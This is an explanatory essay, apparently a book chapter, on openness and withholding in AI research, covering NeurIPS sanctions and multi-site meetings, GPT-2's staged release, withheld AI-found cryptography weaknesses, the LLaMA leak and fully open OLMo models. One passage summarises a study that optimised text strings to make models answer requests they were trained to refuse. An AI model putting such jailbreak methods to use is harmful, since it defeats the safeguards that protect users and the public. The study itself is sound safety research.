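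A government that wants to keep an advantage has more to gain from controlling things it can withhold, such as advanced chips and unpublished work. Reuters reports that Washington has already restricted sales of advanced technology to hundreds of Chinese companies and universities. Sanctions can also be used to punish an organization by isolating it, in which case it matters little whether a particular paper is dangerous. That purpose conflicts directly with Merton's norm of universalism.

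Paul Triolo, who studies US–Chinese relations at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told WIRED that Chinese attendance at NeurIPS serves American interests, though some US officials want the two countries' scientists to work separately. Evidence on doctoral students suggests that the United States would attract fewer researchers trained in China if it made their former colleagues unwelcome.

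### One conference in several countries

Visa rules can exclude researchers because of their nationality, even if their institutions are not under sanctions. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, visa refusals and delays prevented many African researchers from attending a workshop run by the group Black in AI. ICLR chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 conference partly to avoid such problems. The pandemic moved that conference online, but ICLR met in Kigali in 2023. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time it takes to apply for a US visa.

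The problem matters more at a conference than at a journal because publication can depend on attendance. NeurIPS requires authors to present accepted papers in person at an official site. An author who cannot attend for a serious reason may send a substitute, but if nobody registers and presents the paper, NeurIPS can withdraw the acceptance.

In 2025 NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City to its main meeting in San Diego and endorsed an affiliated European meeting, EurIPS. The Mexican site drew 463 people and San Diego about 24,500, so fewer than 2% of in-person attendees went to Mexico City. The second site may have been essential for some of them, but it did little to spread the conference across countries.

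The 2026 conference is divided more evenly among its sites. The main site is Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, of which 48 went to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta. Authors gave their preferred location before the organizers assigned their papers to a site. NeurIPS (2026) says its main goal in allocating places is fair access for participants worldwide. A researcher who cannot enter the United States can now present a paper in Australia or France.

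But other countries refuse visas too. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026, and Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) reports that visa problems kept Chinese authors away even though they had submitted the most papers. Splitting a conference between cities also makes it harder for attendees to meet. Sydney is 16 hours ahead of Atlanta in December, so a 9 a.m. talk in Sydney starts at 5 p.m. the previous day in Atlanta.

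Holding the conference abroad does not free NeurIPS from US sanctions, because the foundation that runs it is still an American organization. Some researchers have suggested moving the foundation to another country. That would help only partly, since sanctions also bind US citizens and residents as individuals, including many of the people who review papers and run the conference. The new host country might also have sanctions of its own.

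### Chinese participation afterwards

The China Computer Federation does not seem to have carried out its threat to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue. In late May, after the deadline for papers, the *NeurIPS 2026* page on the conference directory myhuiban still showed the federation's top grade, A. This is weak evidence, because a third-party listing may be out of date. The China Association for Science and Technology had not withdrawn its measures when *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* appeared on 28 March, and the association's travel money would not have helped researchers who relied on other funders.

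Even a real downgrade might have had little effect. Leiphone reports that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence after the federation lowered its grade. A grade is only one reason to choose a conference, and researchers who want an international career also need recognition outside China.

NeurIPS as a whole kept growing in 2026. Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that it accepted 7,896 main-track papers, 49% more than the year before, and they put attendance at about 35,000. These totals make a collapse in Chinese participation unlikely, since other countries would have had to replace a very large number of papers, but growth elsewhere could hide a smaller decline.

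Chinese institutions also dominated ICML in July, according to NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), but authors had submitted their papers in January, before the dispute. The NeurIPS organizing committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Liu Tieyan is the conference's first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

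Chinese researchers thus remained visible at NeurIPS, but invitations to a few prominent people are weak evidence about the thousands who review. Some may have submitted papers as usual and quietly declined to review. Detecting that would require figures on how many people in each country accepted and declined reviewing work in 2026 and in earlier years.

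## GPT-2 in 2019 and cryptography in 2026: results withheld as dangerous

The NeurIPS sanctions rule restricted papers because of who had written them, but AI companies also withhold results that other people might misuse. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce false news. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government instead of publishing them. Merton's norm of common ownership has no exception for dangerous findings, so AI researchers have had to work out when one is justified.

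### The announcement of GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text and could continue almost any opening in fluent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It therefore released a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI accepted that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks.

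*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers mostly disapproved of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. VentureBeat pointed out that nobody else could completely verify the results without the full model. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold it but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

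The complaint about verification is more serious. If GPT-2 was nothing special, other researchers lost little by not having it, but they still had to take OpenAI's word for what it could do and how dangerous it was. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model. Critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also makes fakes. The article replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

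### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2, MIT Technology Review reported. The company would publish successively larger versions and look for harm between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

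In the meantime, selected research institutions studied the full model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found its articles. In one group, 72% judged an article by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for a real one from The New York Times. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model thus gained only 0.19 points over the 774-million version, which had gained 0.65 over the 355-million one. By this measure, releasing the full model in November added little to the danger from the versions already public. But the survey measured whether readers believed a single article and did not test whether a campaign of such articles would change anyone's vote.

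Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and got it to produce propaganda for each. OpenAI built a program that recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on without human judgment and other evidence. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that one article in a hundred comes from a model and that the detector also misjudges 5% of human articles. Among 10,000 articles, it would flag

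100 × 0.95 = 95 by the model, and

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 by people,

so about five out of six accusations would be false.

### The copies

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made a copy of the full GPT-2 and would release it. After discussions with OpenAI and others, he decided not to, partly because he did not want to undermine the first serious attempt at caution in the field. His copy also proved much weaker than the original.

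Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model as large as the full GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the half-size version. WIRED reported that training it took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. They argued that anyone with that much money could do the same and that researchers needed the model to study defences. In October Google published T5, a language model with up to 11 billion weights, seven times as many as GPT-2.

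OpenAI therefore kept others from having a comparable model for just over six months. In November it acknowledged that larger models were already out, but it completed its staged release anyway as an example for other developers. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August it had said that staged release and research partnerships would probably be central to responsible publication, and it later concluded that both were worth repeating.

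The partnerships were more clearly useful than the delay, because they produced measurements that nobody had in February 2019. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never very useful to propagandists, or that they used it without anybody noticing. Other developers have since delayed releases for much less time. In 2026, for example, the developer of GLM-5.3, a model with advanced hacking ability, waited two weeks before releasing its weights.

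### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

During the dispute, both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers have debated for decades whether to publish software flaws. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), then at Oxford, examined that comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They proposed judging whether publishing a result increases its misuse by comparing how much publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it.

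Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they can't understand and apply it. A paper full of mathematics helps fewer criminals than a ready-to-run program. Publication helps defenders if it leads more people to work on the problem, the problem has a good solution, and that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

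Some invented figures show how much can depend on the solution. Suppose that ten criminal groups would find a certain software flaw on their own and that publication would reveal it to a hundred. Let the danger be the number of groups that know about the flaw multiplied by the share of computers still open to attack. If nobody publishes, the defenders do not know about the flaw and fix nothing, so the danger is

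10 × 100% = 10.

If publication leads the defenders to fix 95% of computers, it falls to

100 × 5% = 5.

But if they can fix only 40%, it rises to

100 × 60% = 60.

Software is usually closer to the better case. By custom, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a set time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishes. One company can fix millions of machines by sending an update over the internet. The deadline also pressures makers who would prefer to do nothing.

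AI research often lacks these advantages. GPT-2's articles exploited readers' trust, which no company can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against assuming that openness favours defence just because it often does in software. They recommended also learning from other fields and writing rules suited to AI. This does not justify secrecy in general, because the test covers only misuse and leaves out publication's benefits to science, and most AI papers have little potential for misuse.

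The test is also hard to apply in advance. In February 2019 nobody knew how soon others would copy GPT-2 or how believable its articles were. The developers are usually best placed to estimate such things, but they also have an interest in the answer.

### Rules for publication

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with questions in its checklist for authors. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It recommended that authors discuss the possible consequences of their work openly and that research managers praise those who point out risks. It also asked laboratories to consider harms early in a project and conferences to set up a separate review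 for papers that raise serious concerns.

Early review is the most useful of these recommendations. By the time a conference reviewer reads about a dangerous method, the paper may have been on arXiv for weeks, and rejecting it would change little. A separate review also needs people who understand both the method and its possible misuse, and conferences already struggle to find enough ordinary reviewers. None of these rules affects a laboratory that doesn't submit the work.

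### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

A company that withholds research to protect a product can say that it is doing so to prevent misuse. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it offered the model only as a paid service. It said this would let it respond to misuse and help pay for its research. Both were true, and a developer that offers a service does keep control that it would lose by publishing the weights. But when a policy serves both purposes, outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to the company.

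OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went further and did not disclose the model's size, training data, computing power or training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was still a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

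Google DeepMind seems to have withheld research mainly because of competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had also blocked research that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than competitors' models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Withholding instructions for building a dangerous model may protect the public, but people need to know if a model in everyday use is unsafe.

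A team from Stanford and other universities publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The team changed the questions and the list of companies for the 2025 edition, which may explain some of the fall. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a lot, though IBM has less to lose because it is not competing to build the most capable models.

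Safety and commercial motives for withholding results are sometimes nearly impossible to separate. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR had access to the company's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could accelerate other developers. A company might redact such evidence because it thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, but a company without that worry would redact the same passages to protect its lead. At least METR saw the evidence before it was redacted, so one outside organization could check the conclusions.

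One rough way to judge a claim of danger is to look at what the company withholds. A company worried about misuse can keep secret only the details that would help an attacker, show them to trusted outsiders and publish results that damage its own reputation. A company protecting its market position has reason to withhold anything embarrassing or useful to a competitor. OpenAI did fairly well by this standard with GPT-2, since it published the method, let outside researchers study the model and eventually released it. It did much worse with the GPT-4 report, which left out even the model's size.

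Laboratories still publish results. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), released on 22 November, gave the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

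These figures help governments and researchers follow the speed of progress, which outsiders could hardly have estimated from products alone. But they do not show how the laboratories achieved it, so nobody can repeat the work or build on it, as other teams did with AlexNet. Companies now often share measurements without the methods behind them.

### What the laboratories found in cryptography

The 2026 findings concern the mathematics that keeps online payments and private messages secret. In public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message with a published number, but only the holder of a matching secret number can unlock it. The best-known system, RSA, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but people trust RSA because experts have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed.

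A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and the other main system, elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore published replacements called post-quantum standards in 2024. The most important ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Anthropic published several attacks that its models helped to find. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published papers on an attack against certain lattice problems. Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that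 this attack would take a quantum computer of astronomical size.

The withheld findings are weaknesses in cryptography that people use now. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

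Anthropic thus published attacks that nobody could yet carry out or that targeted systems nobody used, and withheld those that affected systems in use. Applying Shevlane and Dafoe's test would lead to the same decisions. Publishing the attack on HAWK exposed no one and warned NIST and other cryptographers before anyone relied on the system. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones.

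### The reported request for a pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, appears to have wanted to limit the research itself as well as the publication of results. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report of 3 December that the agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also describes a request from the administration and says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

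According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. The joint statement does not mention a pause. Both accounts of a request rely on unnamed sources, so it remains uncertain whether there was one. They are consistent with The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, which reports that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates the order to mid-November and quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". However, a company might give such an order even without a government request.

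In an article published on 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. The joint statement, issued the next day, cites the article. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but distinguishes this from holding back discovery itself. She argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

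This answers the case for a general halt, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about theft. If a laboratory finds an attack and a foreign government steals it, that government gains something it might not have found for years. Whether the research is worth that risk depends on how well the laboratory guards its findings and how soon others would make the same discoveries independently. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third with similar models could too.

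Secrecy also caused problems that week. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. But nobody said publicly which codes were affected or how badly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that speculation grew increasingly dire without those details. Some people also confused the secret findings with the published papers on lattices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

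Even well-informed people gave different impressions of the findings. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version most websites and banks use. Both accounts may be right, since an attack can weaken a code without breaking it at the key sizes in use.

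The most useful reassurance came from outside the companies. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). In 2019, EFF had complained that OpenAI gave readers a warning without evidence. Having a trusted outsider confirm a secret result partly answers this objection, though ordinary cryptographers still cannot check it.

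### The NSA and cryptographers in the 1970s

The NSA had tried to restrain public research on cryptography once before. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on the subject in secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced RSA the following year. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE in a letter that presenting such work at an international meeting might violate weapons export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, so that the students would not face the legal risk.

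The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that some papers could harm national security and sought a system for reviewing them. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not compel them. One panel member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary. Some researchers sent in papers, but the practice gradually faded, and cryptography became an open academic field.

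Publication was clearly right in the 1970s by Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA had found ways to protect messages, so publishing them mainly helped defenders. These methods later made online shopping and banking possible. Foreign governments and criminals could use them too, which was a loss for the NSA because it wanted to read their messages. The AI companies' findings, by contrast, are attacks, so publishing them could directly help people who want to steal data.

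Secrecy did not prevent rediscovery either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, and Clifford Cocks described a version of RSA there in 1973. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but researchers in the United States found the same ideas independently within a few years.

A discovery at IBM is a closer parallel to 2026. In 1974 its engineers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed DES, the American encryption standard, to resist it. IBM kept the attack secret after talks with the NSA, as the IBM researcher Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For the some sixteen years that the secret lasted, DES users were safe from the attack, but designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it.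 FEAL, a Japanese cipher introduced in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it.

The government may find it easier to control such work now than in the 1970s. Anyone with mathematical training could then work on public-key cryptography with pencil and paper, and the researchers were spread across many universities. The recent discoveries came from unreleased models at a few companies, which the NSA can approach directly. That advantage will last only until other laboratories, including foreign ones, have similarly capable models.

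### Applying the test to both cases

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Cryptography in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the result anyway? | Yes. Two graduates released a copy within about six months, using $50,000 worth of computing | Probably in time, but few organizations have comparable models |
| Could they use it once it was public? | Yes, with modest skill, but they could already hire people to write false news | Uncertain. An attack may need great skill and computing power |
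| Do defenders have a remedy? | Only a partial one. Detectors make mistakes and readers remain easy to fool | Yes. Post-quantum standards already exist |
| Can the remedy reach everyone in time? | No | Only over several years, and it cannot protect messages that attackers have already copied |

By this test, the case for delaying GPT-2 is fairly weak. Defenders could not use the extra months to fix the underlying problem, and attackers could soon get a similar model elsewhere. The delay did let researchers measure the danger, and it had few drawbacks because the paper already explained the method. By November, releasing the full model gave attackers hardly anything new and let more researchers study detection.

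The case for withholding the cryptographic attacks is much stronger than it was for GPT-2 because defenders can use the time. They don't need the details, since the advice is to switch to the post-quantum standards whichever current code is weak. A bank could act on a vague warning at once in 2026, while readers warned vaguely about false news in 2019 could do little. Attackers also learn from the warning that there are weaknesses worth looking for, but without it few organizations would hurry to replace their systems.

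It is also not obvious when publication becomes safe. The NSA warns, in a notice quoted by Tsai, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Replacing a code protects new messages but not those already collected, so publishing an attack after the switch could still expose old secrets. But if the attack stayed hidden indefinitely, other designers might repeat the mistake, as FEAL's did, and the NSA, which reads foreign communications, could exploit the weakness against anyone who had not switched.

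Software researchers deal with part of this problem by setting a deadline, after which they publish even if the maker has done nothing. The joint statement sets no deadline. Ninety days would be far too short to replace cryptography across the internet, but a promise to reconsider publication by a certain date, with independent cryptographers taking part, would give slow organizations a reason to act. It would also make it harder for the companies or the government to keep the findings secret merely because it suits them.

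## Llama and OLMo: open weights compared with fully open models

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights but offered GPT-3 only as a service. In February 2023 Meta tried something in between with LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave only to researchers it had approved. Somebody leaked the weights within days, and by July Meta was letting almost anyone download the next version. Downloadable weights make a lot of research possible, but they do not show what data a model was trained on. To study that data, researchers use fully open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle.

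### The leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four versions of the model, with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, and that this held back work on bias, abusive output and false statements.

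On 3 March a torrent link to the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass it on to others, so there is no central copy to delete. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak, defended its approach and asked websites to take copies down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because most of the public still had no easy access to the model, but anyone with bad intentions could find it.

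Sharing weights with approved people is fragile because one leak is enough. Suppose that a developer approves 1,000 people and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, through dishonesty or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Better vetting lowers the risk from each person, but a scheme that admits enough researchers to be useful will still be hard to keep secure.

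Meta at first fought the copies, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download after accepting a licence. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 count of nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

### Research that needed the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists about a dozen studies that relied on downloadable models. Three of them show the kinds of access researchers need.

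In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They recorded the numbers passing between the model's parts, replaced some with numbers produced by a different sentence and watched how the prediction changed. They traced the answer "Mary" mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. This required reading and overwriting the model's calculations as it ran, which a service that returns only text does not allow.

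Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for strings of text that would make a model answer requests it had been trained to refuse. They used the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string were most likely to produce a compliant answer, because trying strings at random would have taken far too long. They developed the strings on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and found that some also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The work exposed a weakness that the closed developers had missed, but it also showed that attackers can use one company's open weights to prepare attacks on another company's service.

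The third study, by Tim Dettmers and colleagues (2023), made it much cheaper to fine-tune a large model. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA needs

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 gigabytes

of memory, more than any single graphics card had at the time. Dettmers and colleagues compressed each weight to half a byte, which brought this down to about 33 gigabytes, and trained only a small set of additional weights. The whole job then fitted on one 48-gigabyte card. They needed the weights themselves, because they had to store them in a new form.

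A downloaded model also stays available, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce.

None of these studies required the weights to be public, however. Meta's original scheme would have been enough if it had worked. Tan and colleagues describe another option, the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that lets researchers inspect and change the inner workings of open models on shared computers. A company could offer similar access to a closed model, but it would then decide who may study the model and could end an inconvenient project. Open weights are therefore useful to science partly because they let researchers work independently of the developer.

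### Marginal risk in six steps

In the debate after the leak, people often disagreed because they compared open models with different things. One study showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to existing dangers. Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that release open models, including Meta, but the steps do not favour either side. The table applies them to one claimed harm, sexual images made by altering photographs of people without their consent.

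| Step | Altered intimate images, as judged in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this. A bot on the messaging app Telegram, built on older technology, made more than 100,000 such images of women |
| 3. List the existing defences | Social media sites can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across sites |
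| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Users have fine-tuned open models to depict particular people, and others can then use those versions without any skill. They easily get round the filters. There are documented victims |
| 5. Consider how defences could adapt | Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a phone. Websites can refuse to host versions made for this purpose, and legislators can punish people who make or share the images |
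| 6. State the assumptions | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer, and some will move to small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm and that good defences would be hard to find. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so their conclusion may not apply to the hacking models of 2026.

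The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Each release raises the baseline for the next, so many small increases can also add up to a large risk that nobody judged as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method, which does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

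### The NTIA report

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the government to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, did the study and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counted only marginal risks, meaning those greater than the risks from closed models, other technology and open models already in circulation.

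NTIA found that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out doing so later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to act. It judged that no model at the time gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it found a clear increase in risk from abusive sexual images, including images of children. This was the best-documented harm, but it came from models formally outside the study, because the order had directed NTIA to study models with at least tens of billions of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models that people used to make such images, had only 860 million.

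Nobody can recall released weights, so waiting for evidence is riskier than it would be if a government could reverse its mistake. NTIA warned that proof of a danger might come only after a model's release. Its best answer was to test the leading closed models. Open models tend to reach similar abilities within months or years, so a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model has some time to prepare. This works only if evaluators compare models systematically with the existing alternatives, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to do so.

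### What weights leave hidden

Researchers with a model's weights can test what it does and study how it does it, but the reasons often lie in the training data. For example, outsiders can only guess whether Llama solved a benchmark problem or had seen it before. Meta said it trained the first version on Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and several websites, but it did not publish the exact text, so outsiders cannot search it for the test questions.

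Anyone can check whether OLMo's training text contained the questions used to test it. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion weights, together with about six trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text, the code, the training logs and copies of the models saved at intervals during training. A researcher can search the text for copies of a test question and compare the model's scores on questions with and without copies. The saved versions also show when the model began to answer a question correctly. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study by Arb Research and several universities that used Olmo 3 in this way. It found that reworded copies of benchmark questions, which a search for exact matches would miss, can make models appear to have improved more than they have.

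Researchers can also misjudge a training method when they can't see a model's training data. One common method rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which some open-weight models improved just as much when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. The models may have already seen the test questions, so that almost any further training would bring out the answers, but nobody can confirm this when the data is secret. Ai2 therefore published a set of practice problems after removing overlaps with the earlier training text.

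Even so, a matching passage does not prove that the model learned its answer from it. The best test is to retrain the model without the passage, but few people can afford to do that for a model with 32 billion weights. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open models that are cheaper to retrain, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Researchers can run many more experiments on these, though small models do not always behave like large ones.

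### The dispute over "open source"

Since 1998 the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has judged which software licences count as open source. In October 2024 it published a definition of open source AI, which requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. But the developer does not have to publish data that it has no right to share, such as medical records, so a model can count as open source without being fully open.

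Some critics wanted the definition to require the data itself, because a description is not enough to repeat the training or search the data for test questions. Meta calls Llama open source, although the licence forbids some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative says that Llama does not qualify. Meta objected that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that the older definitions for software did not fit such complex systems.

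Meta is right that the definition of open-source software does not settle how to treat data. But the definition does rule out limits on who may use a product and for what purpose, and Llama's licence contains such limits. The open-source label also has legal value, because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements.

Many users care more about what they can do with a model than about how open it is. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Some members insisted on published data and code or on a proper open-source licence. Others accepted any release that gave them privacy, reliability and control. Download figures suggest that the second attitude is far more common. Tan and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, one small Llama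 model had about six million downloads a month and a similar OLMo model had 29,000. Llama was also much better known, so the gap doesn't only reflect how much users value openness.

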